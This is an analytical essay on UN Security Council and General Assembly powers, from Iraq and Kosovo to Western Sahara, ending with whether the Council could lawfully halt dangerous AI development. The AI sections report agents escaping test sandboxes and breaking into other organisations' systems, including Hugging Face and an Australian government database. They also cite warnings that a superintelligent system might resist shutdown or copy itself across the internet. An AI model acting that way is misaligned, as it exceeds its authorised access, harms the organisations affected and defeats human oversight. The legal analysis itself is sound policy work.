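In July 2016, Sir John Chilcot's official inquiry into Britain's role in the Iraq war found that the way the government had decided there was a legal basis for the invasion was "far from satisfactory", though it did not rule on whether the invasion was lawful. Lord Goldsmith, the attorney general, had asked Tony Blair, the prime minister, to confirm that Iraq had committed a further material breach. Blair's office replied the next day that it had, but the inquiry could not establish what evidence he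 had relied on. The British government had therefore made on its own a judgement that critics thought belonged to the Council. The inquiry also concluded that war was not yet a last resort and that Britain had undermined the Council's authority. A Dutch inquiry had gone further in 2010, finding that the invasion had no adequate mandate in international law.

The Council dealt with the invasion of Iraq much as it had dealt with Kosovo. In May 2003 it recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers and lifted the embargo, without saying that the invasion had been lawful.

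### Iran, 2026

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, they could not use the revival argument. The Council had adopted its Iran resolutions under Articles 40 and 41, which do not cover armed force, so snapback restored sanctions but did not authorise force. Self-defence was the only ground left in the Charter. The United States had already used it to justify its June 2025 strikes, which it told the Council were collective self-defence with Israel against the danger of an Iranian nuclear weapon.

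Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also strike first when an attack is about to begin, but a bomb that Iran might build later is hard to fit into that exception. Defenders of strikes on Iran reply that waiting for a nuclear attack would be absurd. They also argue that a new strike only continued a conflict in which Israel and Iran had been exchanging fire since 2024. That argument is weaker for the February 2026 strikes, because the fighting of June 2025 had ended in a ceasefire. Negotiations with Iran were also under way, which makes it harder to show that force was necessary.

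The Council condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours but made no finding on the strikes that opened the war. On 7 April China and Russia vetoed a draft resolution on the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route between Iran and Oman. According to Gaston (2026), in *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session*, the draft demanded that Iran stop attacking merchant ships and encouraged states to co-ordinate defensive efforts to keep the strait open. It also urged all sides to de-escalate, but its specific demands were on Iran, and it did not order the United States or Israel to stop fighting. Global Issues therefore overstates what the draft would have done when it describes recent vetoes as having blocked drafts to end the war.

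Diplomacy moved outside the Council. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the fighting and reopen the strait, but it broke down within weeks, as Al-Jbori recounts, and the United States resumed its blockade of Iranian ports. Article 42 lists a blockade among the measures the Council may take when sanctions are not enough.

### Did Kosovo set a precedent?

Critics feared in 1999 that other states would follow NATO in using force without the Council's authorization. Just before the bombing, the German lawyer Bruno Simma wrote that only a "thin red line" separated NATO's position from legality, but he warned against turning an exception into a general policy. Several NATO governments insisted that the case was unique, as Council members had said of Somalia and Haiti.

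The precedent has been legally weak. A new right to use force would need wide acceptance by states, and most have rejected a right of humanitarian intervention. The Group of 77, then made up of 133 developing countries, did so in April 2000. In 2005 world leaders agreed that governments have a responsibility to protect people from genocide and similar crimes, but they placed any collective use of force under the Council. Britain is the main exception. It justified its air strikes on Syria in April 2018, after a chemical attack, as a response to extreme humanitarian need. The United States and France took part in the strikes but did not make the same argument. Russia's draft resolution condemning the strikes failed, but eight Council members voted against it, compared with twelve against the 1999 draft.

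The political effect is harder to measure. In his February 2022 speech announcing the invasion of Ukraine, Vladimir Putin complained about the bombing of Belgrade but claimed self-defence as his legal ground. He would probably have invaded even if NATO had not intervened in Kosovo, but NATO's example gave him an answer to governments that accused him of ignoring the Council.

The arguments for later wars also suggest that the critics were worried about the wrong exception to the ban on force. The United States and Britain relied on old Council resolutions in 2003, and Russia claimed self-defence in 2022, as the United States did in 2025. None of them needed a right of humanitarian intervention. A broad reading of self-defence is more useful to a government that wants to avoid the Council, because Article 51 is already in the Charter and the government can invoke it without a vote.

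NATO's intervention in Kosovo also influenced efforts to restrain the veto. NATO had bypassed the Council because it expected a Russian and possibly a Chinese veto. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) traces the French proposal to restrain the veto in cases of mass atrocities to ideas that French officials began working on in late 1999, after the intervention.

### Uniting for Peace

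NATO's governments did not take Kosovo to the General Assembly, although a procedure for doing so had existed for almost fifty years. In the summer of 1950 the Soviet Union ended its boycott of the Council and began vetoing resolutions on Korea. On 3 November the Assembly adopted resolution 377, "Uniting for Peace". Under this resolution, if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting on a threat, a breach of the peace or aggression, the Assembly is to take up the matter at once. It may recommend collective measures, including armed force in the last two cases.

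If the Assembly is not sitting, it can meet within 24 hours in an emergency special session. The Council can call one with nine votes, and no permanent member can veto the decision because it is procedural. A majority of UN members can also call one. The Assembly's recommendations need two thirds of the states present and voting. Security Council Report counts eight sessions that the Council called and five uses of the procedure by the Assembly.

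The Assembly has recommended force under this procedure only once. In February 1951, with Chinese troops fighting in Korea, it found that China had engaged in aggression and called on states to assist the UN's operation there. Security Council Report says lawyers still disagree about whether the Assembly was authorising something new or supporting what the Council had already approved. The question matters because Article 2(4), which bans the use of force, still applies after an Assembly vote. The Assembly can recommend that states help a country defend itself against attack, since they already have that right. On the usual view, it cannot make an otherwise unlawful attack lawful, so a vote on Kosovo would have given NATO political cover but not legal authority.

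The General Assembly's greatest success in acting when the Council was deadlocked came in 1956. Israel invaded Egypt at the end of October under a plan agreed with Britain and France, which wanted to retake the Suez Canal. Britain and France vetoed a call for Israel to withdraw. The Council then voted seven to two to call an emergency session of the Assembly, a decision they could not veto. The Assembly called for a ceasefire on 2 November and within days created the United Nations Emergency Force (UNEF), the first armed UN peacekeeping force. The invaders withdrew by March 1957, though probably more because of American financial pressure on Britain than because of the Assembly's vote.

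The force could operate only where governments consented. Egypt accepted the force, but Israel refused to have it on its side of the line, as Dearborn Blog's *Uniting for Peace* (2025) notes. In May 1967 Egypt withdrew its consent, the UN pulled the troops out, and war broke out within three weeks.

The Council last called an emergency session of the General Assembly in February 2022, two days after Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. Russia voted against the session but could not stop it. On 2 March the Assembly deplored Russia's aggression and demanded that it withdraw, by 141 votes to 5 with 35 abstentions. Russia did not withdraw, but the Assembly had more effect where its members could act without Russia. In April 2022 it suspended Russia from the UN Human Rights Council, and in November it recommended a register of war damage, which the Council of Europe set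 up six months later.

Support for Ukraine in the Assembly has also fallen. When the Assembly called again for a just peace in February 2025, only 93 states voted in favour, and the United States voted against. Falling support weakens an Assembly recommendation, which states can choose whether to follow, more than it would weaken a binding Council decision.

### Certain Expenses and the limits of a recommendation

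The cost of UNEF led to the main legal ruling on the Assembly's powers. The Soviet Union refused to pay its share of UN peacekeeping in the Middle East and the Congo, arguing that only the Council could create such forces. France paid for UNEF but not for the Congo operation. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether these costs were "expenses of the Organization", which members must pay under Article 17. In its *Certain Expenses* opinion of July 1962, the Court decided by nine votes to five that they were.

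The Court pointed out that Article 24 gives the Council "primary" responsibility for peace, not sole responsibility. Article 11(2) requires the Assembly to refer to the Council any question on which "action" is necessary. The Soviet Union read that as covering all peacekeeping, but the Court took "action" to mean coercion, which only the Council can order. UNEF had entered Egypt with Egypt's agreement and was not there to coerce anyone, so the Assembly could create it.

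The General Assembly can discuss threats to peace and recommend action, but it cannot order states to keep the peace, because Article 25 of the Charter obliges members to carry out only the Security Council's decisions. The Assembly does have binding powers over the UN's own affairs, including the budget. It can therefore require all members to help pay for troops that some states have volunteered, though it cannot order any state to send them.

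Even the bill was hard to enforce. The Soviet Union and France still refused to pay, and by late 1964 the Soviet Union was so far behind that it should have lost its Assembly vote under Article 19. To avoid a confrontation, the Assembly went almost a whole session without formal votes, and in August 1965 the United States stopped insisting on the penalty. The Council has created most peacekeeping missions since then.

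Article 12 bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Council is dealing with it, but this restriction has weakened. Both bodies now routinely work on the same conflicts, and the Court accepted this practice in 2004. The Assembly also meets throughout the year, so it seldom needs Uniting for Peace, which now serves mainly to draw attention and speed things up. In December 2016, without using that procedure, the Assembly created a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria, after vetoes had blocked the Council. The body cannot arrest anyone, but it can give national prosecutors evidence for trials.

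### A debate after every veto

Since April 2022, a veto in the Security Council has automatically led to a debate in the General Assembly. Resolution 76/262, which Liechtenstein led and members adopted without a vote, requires the Assembly's president to hold the debate within ten working days, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the situation. The Assembly invites the Council to send a report at least 72 hours beforehand and lets the state that cast the veto speak early in the debate. That state doesn't have to explain itself, but as of March 2026 every state that had cast a veto under this rule had chosen to speak.

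The United States, Britain and France were among the 83 sponsors. Security Council Report suggests that they wanted to embarrass Russia, which had just invaded Ukraine, and that the rule had little effect on them. Britain and France had long since stopped using the veto, and the Assembly already debated American vetoes on Israel in a long-running emergency session.

The Assembly had held at least sixteen such debates by November 2026, but vetoes have not become rarer. Permanent members blocked an average of 3.7 drafts and amendments a year from 2015 to 2024, and they have blocked at least 23, or about five a year, in the four and a half years since the rule began. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza explain much of the increase, so the figures do not show that the debates are useless, but they give no sign that the debates deter vetoes. In an April 2024 debate, Russia's deputy ambassador dismissed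 the rule as self-promotion by the country that drafted it, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly debates Security Council’s rising veto use* (2024).

The Assembly debates have given other states a regular chance to question the permanent members in public. In March 2024, after an American veto on Gaza, the Council's ten elected members used one to make their first joint statement in the Assembly. In July 2022, Denmark suggested that the elected members' united voice had helped save cross-border aid to Syria after a Russian veto. That may be right, but the Assembly debate did not bring about the compromise, which the Council had reached nine days earlier.

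General Assembly debates seldom lead to decisions. Neither of the two held in the 2025–26 session, on Gaza and on the Strait of Hormuz, produced a resolution. After the Hormuz debate, the Assembly president's office listed steps such as supporting the ceasefire and using the Secretary-General's envoys. The Assembly has often recommended such steps, and Gaston argues that this time it missed an opportunity. One proposal would create a standing group to prepare a draft resolution after each veto. Security Council Report sees some value in the idea but warns that it could add bureaucracy to work that interested states already do.

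### Western Sahara, October 2026

Russia's veto of 30 October 2026 has given the Assembly a good opportunity to do more than debate the conflict in Western Sahara. Morocco annexed most of the former Spanish colony after 1975 and fought the Polisario Front, which wants independence. In 1991 the Council created a mission, MINURSO, to monitor a ceasefire and prepare a referendum. The two sides never agreed on who could vote, and Polisario left the ceasefire in 2020. MINURSO operated by consent, without Chapter VII powers, so the Assembly could in principle create a similar mission.

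In October 2025 the Council renewed the UN mission for Western Sahara for a year and took Morocco's autonomy plan as the basis for talks. A year later the United States proposed a draft that would have described autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as the only feasible solution and replaced the peacekeepers with a political mission after April 2027 (Lederer, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, 2026). The draft won eleven votes, but Russia vetoed it. Russia then proposed a simple one-year renewal, which failed with three votes in favor, the United States against and eleven abstentions (Xinhua, *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara*, 2026).

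Russia's veto was only part of the reason the UN mission in Western Sahara ended. The mission would have survived if six of the eleven abstaining members had supported the Russian draft and the United States had not vetoed it. Its mandate ran out the day after the vote, and the UN began to wind it up on 1 November. The force had an authorised strength of 534 and an annual budget of more than $62 million, according to ABC News' *UN’s peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years* (2026). Morocco's royal palace welcomed the mission's end. Polisario had thanked Russia for the veto but called the loss of the mission unacceptable.

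The Assembly debated the veto on 10 and 11 November without taking a decision. Supporters of each side claimed success. The North Africa Post's *UN General Assembly Debate on Russian Veto Draws Broad Backing* (2026) reported wide support for Morocco's plan. García's *La Asamblea General de la ONU deja al descubierto las diferencias* (2026) stressed divisions; it appeared on a site sympathetic to the Sahrawis, the people of the territory. Latvia, for example, said it had voted for the American draft without recognising Moroccan sovereignty.

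On 7 December the Assembly reaffirmed the territory's right to self-determination by 173 votes to 2, with the United States and Israel against. Even Morocco voted in favour. The Assembly votes on such a text every year, and this one dates from 7 October, more than three weeks before the veto, although *173 países reafirman en Naciones Unidas que la descolonización sigue pendiente* (Observer, 2026), on another pro-Sahrawi site, presents the vote as a forceful message after the mission's end. The text keeps the territory on the UN's decolonisation agenda but does not replace the observers.

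Gaston, in *Beyond the Veto*, urges the Assembly to use its own powers to preserve the mission's work. It has several options:

- **A new observer mission.** In 1962 the Assembly authorised the UN to run West New Guinea for several months, after the Netherlands and Indonesia had agreed to it. Morocco controls nearly all of Western Sahara and is unlikely to agree. Observers could still work on Polisario's side of the line, much as UNEF stood only on Egypt's, but they would see less and could do little to calm incidents.
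- **A smaller civilian office.** The Assembly could ask the Secretary-General to report on violations and keep contact between the two sides, using envoys and staff outside the territory. This needs less money and less consent. It would also fit with the work of the UN's existing envoy, Staffan de Mistura, with whom the United States says it will continue to work.
- **A question to the International Court.** In 1975 the Court advised the Assembly that Morocco's historical ties to the territory did not amount to sovereignty. A new opinion could clarify what other states owe the Sahrawis, but the first one did not stop Morocco's annexation.

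The civilian office looks the most practical option, but it would still need a majority willing to pay for it while the UN is short of money. States have also been reluctant to let the Assembly take over the Council's work. For example, the plan for a stabilisation mission in Gaza that the Assembly endorsed in September 2025 still left it to the Council to authorise the mission, according to Just Security's *From Peacekeepers to Naval Convoys*.

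## Could the Council lawfully restrain dangerous AI development?

The Security Council probably has the legal power to order states to halt a dangerous AI project, whereas the General Assembly can only recommend that they do so. Article 39 does not limit the kinds of danger that the Council can treat as a threat to the peace, and Article 25 would oblige every UN member to carry out the order, including members that had refused to sign a treaty on AI. The legal case is strongest where AI helps someone build a weapon that international law already bans, and weakest where the danger is a forecast about systems that nobody has built yet.

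Security Council Report describes the Charter as technology-neutral, because its rules on peace and security concern the effects of an act rather than the means used. In 1996, for example, the International Court of Justice advised that the rules on force apply "regardless of the weapons employed". Security Council Report also regards findings under Article 39 as more political than legal, which leaves the Council considerable freedom to judge how serious a threat a new technology poses.

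The Council has not yet used that freedom on AI development. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, published in September 2026, finds that AI's implications for Article 39 "remain underdeveloped". The Council does not lack the power to act, but it has set no precedent on AI development, so lawyers have to argue from its treatment of other dangers.

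### Three cases under Article 39

Suppose a government gives an armed group an AI model, and help in using it, so that the group can make a biological weapon. The Council found in resolution 1540 that the spread of such weapons threatens the peace, and it forbade states to give "any form of support" to non-state actors who try to obtain them. That ban covers an AI model just as it covers a laboratory or a scientist. The Council could treat the government's conduct as a threat to the peace, as it did Libya's refusal to comply with its requests over the Lockerbie bombing.

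In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed to the Council a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Resolution 1540 already largely contains that ban for armed groups.

The argument is weaker when the government's role is unclear. If a company publishes a model that anyone can download and an armed group uses it, the company's government has not obviously supported the group. Resolution 1540 also requires controls on related technology, but only on items covered by treaties, multilateral arrangements or national control lists, and an AI model may not be covered by any of them. The Council could still find a threat without proving that a state was responsible, as it did with the Ebola outbreak, for which nobody was to blame, but it would need stronger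 evidence of a government's responsibility before punishing it.

The second case is a company training a system that its own evaluators cannot control. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when agents built by OpenAI escaped their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests.

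The best precedent is Iran in 2006, when the Council acted on Iran's nuclear capability and unanswered questions about it, before any weapon existed. But Iran had broken its inspection agreement with the IAEA, whereas a company that trains a model that is hard to control may not be breaking any international rule. The Council can find a threat without a breach of law, but the breach was much of what made the case against Iran persuasive. The precedent is also incomplete because the Council made no explicit finding under Article 39 in 2006.

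Russia told the Council in September that each state should decide on its own controls over AI, according to Xinhua's Chinese service. A state that considered its AI companies a domestic matter could not use Article 2(7) to block enforcement under Chapter VII, but the Council would still have to explain why the danger was international. An AI system's escape into computers in another country would be much stronger evidence of that than a poor score on a laboratory test.

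The third case is a general race towards superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every intellectual task. The Council could point to resolutions 1373 and 1540, in which it treated terrorism and the spread of certain weapons as threats without naming a country. But it adopted the first just after terrorists had killed thousands of people, and the weapons in the second already existed. A race also consists of many lawful projects, and no single one need be dangerous. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft by private researchers, affirms in its preamble that AI poses risks at least as severe as nuclear war. As a proposal, it shows only what its drafters believe, but if governments agreed to that wording, it would be useful evidence for a finding under Article 39.

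### Harm that has not happened

Article 39 requires the "existence" of a threat, but the harm itself can lie in the future. Otherwise the Council could never act before an invasion. It is hard to distinguish an existing threat from something that might become one. A government resisting limits on AI would cite the 1946 report that called Franco's Spain only a potential menace. The Council has since found threats on much looser grounds, but it has never said how likely a harm must be.

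The number of expected deaths cannot settle whether AI development is a threat to the peace. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that many experts see around a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, that is 820 million expected deaths. But even a one in 100,000 chance would mean 82,000 expected deaths, far more than Ebola had killed when the Council called it a threat. A test based on expected deaths would therefore let the Council act on almost any claim about extinction, however poor the evidence. The 10 percent figure is also based on expert judgement, with no past cases to check it against.

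In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) compares AI with nuclear weapons in 1953, when people had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and concludes that there is "at present, no such threat from AI". He wrote before the escapes of 2026, which are good evidence that developers can lose control of their systems but caused far less harm than the bombings.

There is a serious argument for acting before such harm occurs. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that a superintelligent system might resist being switched off, or copy itself across the internet before anyone could do so. Security Council Report makes the more general point that the risks of a new technology may be harder to contain by the time they are obvious. This argument justifies acting quickly once there is evidence of a particular danger, but it is not a substitute for that evidence. A finding about one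 escaped system that its makers could not fix would be easy to defend. A finding about the AI race as a whole would probably survive too, because no court could strike it down directly, but it would rest more on the Council's discretion than on precedent.

### Which measures the Charter allows

A demand to suspend AI training fits Article 40, as did resolution 1696's demand that Iran suspend enrichment, including research and development. Iran claimed a treaty right to peaceful nuclear technology and the Council overrode it, so a government could not defeat a suspension by claiming a right to develop AI. But Article 40 covers only provisional measures, so it supports a pause of some months much better than the halt of "potentially decades" that Scher and colleagues have in mind.

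A longer halt would need Article 41. The Council could also use it to ban the sale of AI chips to a country or company, much as resolution 1737 banned supplies for Iranian enrichment. It could freeze a developer's assets, although since the Kadi case European courts would want evidence for the listing. Article 41 also mentions interrupting "means of communication", and Security Council Report notes that lawyers have cited these words as support for measures against digital networks. The Council could therefore order states to cut a data centre off from the internet. The list of measures in Article 41 is open-ended, so the Council would have this power even without those words.

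Inspections also fall under Article 41. The main precedent is the Council's weapons inspections in Iraq under resolution 687, but it is imperfect because Iraq had lost a war and formally accepted the resolution's terms. If a government kept inspectors out of a data centre, they could not force their way in. The government would be violating a binding decision, and the Council would have to choose a further measure.

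Force against a data centre would come under Article 42. The Council need not try sanctions first if it considers that they "would be inadequate", which could matter if a training run were weeks from completion. The article refers to "air, sea, or land forces", so a strict reader could argue that it excludes cyberattacks. Security Council Report describes the contrary argument, that the article is meant to let the Council use whatever force is necessary for peace. This broader reading seems better, since it would be odd if the Council could authorise bombing a data centre but not disabling its computers.

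The law of war is a bigger obstacle to military strikes than the wording of Article 42. It allows attacks only on military objectives, and a commercial data centre that trains a civilian model may not be one, even if the model is very dangerous. The same building may host hospital records and payment systems. The UN's International Law Commission counts the basic rules of the law of war as jus cogens, so a Council authorisation would probably not set them aside. There is no close precedent in the Council's resolutions either, since it never authorised strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

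Finally, the Council could follow the model of resolution 1540 and order every state to regulate its AI developers, which would raise the dispute over whether the Council may legislate. This approach suits AI because most developers are private companies. But when the Council adopted resolution 1540 in 2004, it was reinforcing treaties that already banned biological and chemical weapons. No comparable treaty bans the training of powerful AI, so the Council would be writing the basic rule itself. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI. If governments accepted that argument, the Council would only be enforcing an existing duty, but few have said they accept it.

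### A resolution clause by clause

Suppose a company in State A is training a model that escapes during testing and breaks into computers in two other countries. The company's evaluators report that they cannot prevent another escape, but the company continues training and State A refuses to intervene. A resolution might contain these clauses.

| Clause | What it would do | Main legal objection |
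|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Find that the escape and State A's refusal to stop the training threaten the peace | The serious harm has not happened |
| Suspension | Order State A to halt the training within 72 hours | The company has broken no international rule |
| Threshold | Bar the company from any new training run above 10^24 operations | The number is arbitrary |
| Inspector | Create a technical commission with access to the company's data centres within 24 hours | No treaty gives anyone this role |
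| Supply | Ban sales of AI chips and rented computing power to the company | It harms the company's lawful business |
| Exemptions | Allow existing models, repair of the fault and clusters of up to 16 chips | Other countries' riskier projects continue |
| Expiry | End all the measures after 180 days unless the Council renews them | The danger may outlast the date |

The trigger is fairly secure because it relies on an event that investigators can document. Citing State A's refusal as a further ground follows the Council's approach to Libya. Because the refusal only makes an existing danger worse, this ground is less open to the objection that the Council is reasoning in a circle by making a request and then treating the failure to obey as a threat. That objection would be strong if the refusal stood alone. The suspension does not require the company to have broken the law, because Article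 40 is meant to prevent a situation from getting worse and leaves the question of fault open.

The threshold needs a number because, as *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) points out, law cannot easily define a human-like mind in computational terms. Scher and colleagues would ban training that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor training from 10^22 upwards. An arbitrary limit is not unlawful in itself, since the Council set one when it restricted Iraq's missiles to a range of 150 kilometres.

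A limit of 10^24 operations would be harder to defend as a rule for every state. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the rule would have prohibited a model already in use. The limit would also become less strict over time. The computing needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year, so after two years a run just under the limit could match one that takes 9 × 10^24 operations today. Over 180 days, the computing needed would fall by a factor of only about 1.7. A permanent rule would need a committee to keep lowering the limit, and states could object that they had never agreed to let a committee rewrite their duties.

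The inspector clause would fill a gap in AI oversight. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council on 24 November 2026 that AI needs common methods of verifying risks and "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Council can create its own inspection body under Article 29, as it did for Iraq. State A might reasonably fear that inspectors would pass trade secrets to foreign governments, since the press reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used the Iraq inspections to spy. Confidentiality rules and a say for State A in choosing inspectors would partly address this fear.

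A standing inspectorate would also give the Council a better record to act on. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes following the IAEA's practice by first requiring a developer to correct a fault under closer monitoring, then withdrawing its certification, and referring it to an enforcement body only for serious or repeated violations. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cautions that consequences took decades in Iran's case, which would be far too slow for a training run that lasts months.

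Like most sanctions, the ban on supplies would hurt lawful work along with the dangerous project, but it applies to one company for six months. The exemption for small clusters would weaken the ban only slightly. Scher and colleagues measure clusters in H100s, Nvidia chips that each perform very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so sixteen of them would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

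A resolution that exempted the permanent members' own projects would face a more serious objection, that it treats states unequally. The Charter recognises the sovereign equality of states, but it also lets the Council single out one country for sanctions, so unequal treatment is not automatically unlawful. Such treatment is easier to justify when the target has done something the others have not. Exempting five states from an otherwise general rule would have no such justification. The five also keep nuclear weapons that other countries are forbidden to have, but those countries accepted that inequality by treaty.

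The expiry date addresses the complaint that emergency measures become permanent, but any permanent member could then end the suspension by vetoing its renewal. Tying renewal to evidence would reduce this problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Council in September that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, according to Xinhua. The resolution could lift the measures early if the commission certified that the company had such evidence. The company would then bear the burden of proof, as Iraq did when the Council required it to show that it had disarmed. If the company produced no such evidence by day 180, a member that wanted to let the measures lapse would at least have to explain why.

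Treaties have the same difficulty with end dates. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons as perhaps the closest model for an agreement on AI. START had a fifteen-year term, but the Soviet Union, which had signed it, collapsed before the term ended.

### The 2025 draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, give the Security Council a much smaller role. Their draft agreement would create an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could require closer monitoring, make a country give up its AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what Article XII calls Protective Actions. These include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military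 strikes on data centres.

Article XII treats such actions as a last resort. Parties should first try other steps, such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an "appeal to the UN Security Council for action". But they may skip all of these in an emergency, and may act if the appeal fails. The Executive Council reviews whether each action is necessary and proportionate, but need not approve it in advance.

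The commentary on Article XII cites Chapter VII as a precedent for states protecting themselves by force. Chapter VII is a poor precedent, because it gives the decision to the Council, while Article XII gives it to each party. The commentary also cites the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025, which the Council did not authorise, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, which the United States and Britain carried out without a fresh authorisation.

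Where the Council has not approved force, the draft relies on self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter and says that the speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. This stretches Article 51 further than the strikes on Iran did, since training a model is even harder to describe as an armed attack than enriching uranium. The draft would allow force even when a state was only about to start a prohibited project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to consider unilaterally sabotaging or even attacking rivals' data centres, which would raise the same problem.

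The agreement alone could not solve that problem. Its parties promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, but a treaty cannot take away the rights of states that have not joined it. The Charter's ban on force would also prevail, under Article 103, over any conflicting permission in the agreement. A strike on a non-party's data centre would therefore be unlawful unless it was genuine self-defence or the Council had authorised it.

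The Council could give the agreement the authority it lacks by adopting its limits on training in a binding resolution. The limits would then apply to countries that had refused to sign, and the Council could reserve any decision on force for itself. It endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal in resolution 2231, but Iran had negotiated that deal and accepted its terms. The main purpose of a resolution on superintelligence would be to bind states that had not agreed to the limits, which is what India objected to in 2004.

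## Would Council measures on AI be adopted, obeyed and legitimate?

The United States and China, home to the leading AI developers, can each veto a resolution binding unwilling states to limits on AI. The US government has told the Council that it does not want any global governance of AI. The Council is more likely to agree on rules for terrorists and other non-state actors, but those rules would be the hardest to enforce, because a finished AI model is a file that anyone can copy.

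### The Council's record on AI

Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI and the United States convened the second, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

| Date | Meeting or text | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Formal meeting, convened by Britain | Risks and benefits of AI |
| October 2024 | Presidential statement | Scientific advances in general |
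| December 2024 | Formal meeting, convened by the United States | AI and international peace |
| September 2025 | Open debate, convened by South Korea | AI and international peace |
| 31 December 2025 | Statement by Denmark, France, Greece and Slovenia | Risks and benefits for the Council's work |
| 2 September 2026 | Informal dialogue | Using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts |
| 23 September 2026 | Ministerial meeting, convened by France | Loss of human control over AI |
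| 24 November 2026 | Open debate | Resolving conflicts amid technological change |
| 7 December 2026 | Resolution 2840 | Medical care in war |

The Council as a whole adopted only two of the texts in this list. A presidential statement needs the agreement of all fifteen members, and the one from October 2024 lost most of its practical content during negotiations. According to Security Council Report, members removed a passage encouraging the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in his reports on particular conflicts, as well as references to expert advice and to anticipating the effects of new science.

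Four Council members made the December 2025 statement, and France was the only permanent member among them. They promised to "remain seized of the implications of AI to this mandate" but took no position on how to govern AI, as the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, points out.

Resolution 2840 is firmer, but it concerns how armies use AI, not how companies develop it. The Council called on warring parties to ensure that AI-enabled and autonomous systems do not undermine the protection of medical care, and affirmed that lethal autonomous weapons need human control and judgement, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council adopts resolution on protection of medical care* (2026). Thirteen members voted in favour, and the United States and Russia abstained. AsiaOne's *UN condemns attacks on hospitals during conflicts and demands a halt* (2026) reports that the American representative said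 the text "misstates the law in several important aspects", and that Russia made a similar complaint. Neither country is reported to have singled out the passages on AI, so their abstentions are little evidence of their views on those passages. Denmark, which sponsored the resolution, had wanted stronger enforcement.

The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* argues that repeated debates can still matter, because they help form customary international law and make some positions harder to defend. That may well happen with human control of weapons. It is less likely with limits on AI development, because custom depends on what states accept, and the country with the most AI development to limit has openly objected.

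### What the permanent members have said

All five spoke on 23 September 2026, at the Council's first meeting on the danger of losing control of AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed them, along with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

**The United States** was the most opposed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Global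 Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Security Council Report had already listed the United States among the opponents of centralised international control.

**China** is more supportive of UN governance of AI, but its ambassador, Fu Cong, did not offer to limit Chinese developers. He said every country should be free to choose its AI technology, accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony" and promoted open-source models. In the 2025 debate, China urged the Council to prioritize the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal networks.

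**Russia** has questioned whether AI in general falls within the Council's mandate. According to Xinhua's Chinese service, its representative said in September that any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus. Requiring consensus would give every participant something like a veto.

**France** compared AI to the atom and said states must now regulate AI together. It argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because the technology spreads expertise that people could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

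**Britain** agreed that the companies could not be left to prevent a disaster on their own. But its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said it would pursue a single set of global standards through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027.

So only France made a clear case for a role for the Council, and even France did not propose a binding measure.

### Three possible targets

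The prospects are worst for a measure against a veto holder. On the day of the September meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. An American company's system had entered a foreign government's computers, much like the escape that could support a Council finding, but the United States could veto any order to suspend the company's work. Australia could bring the matter as a dispute under Chapter VI, where a party to the dispute is supposed to abstain from voting. However, members have seldom insisted on that rule, and the Council would normally only make recommendations under that chapter.

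A veto holder might accept limits on AI if its main rival accepted them too. The United States and China have so far agreed on much less. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that they set up a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for communicating about AI incidents during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, but neither arrangement commits them to any limits.

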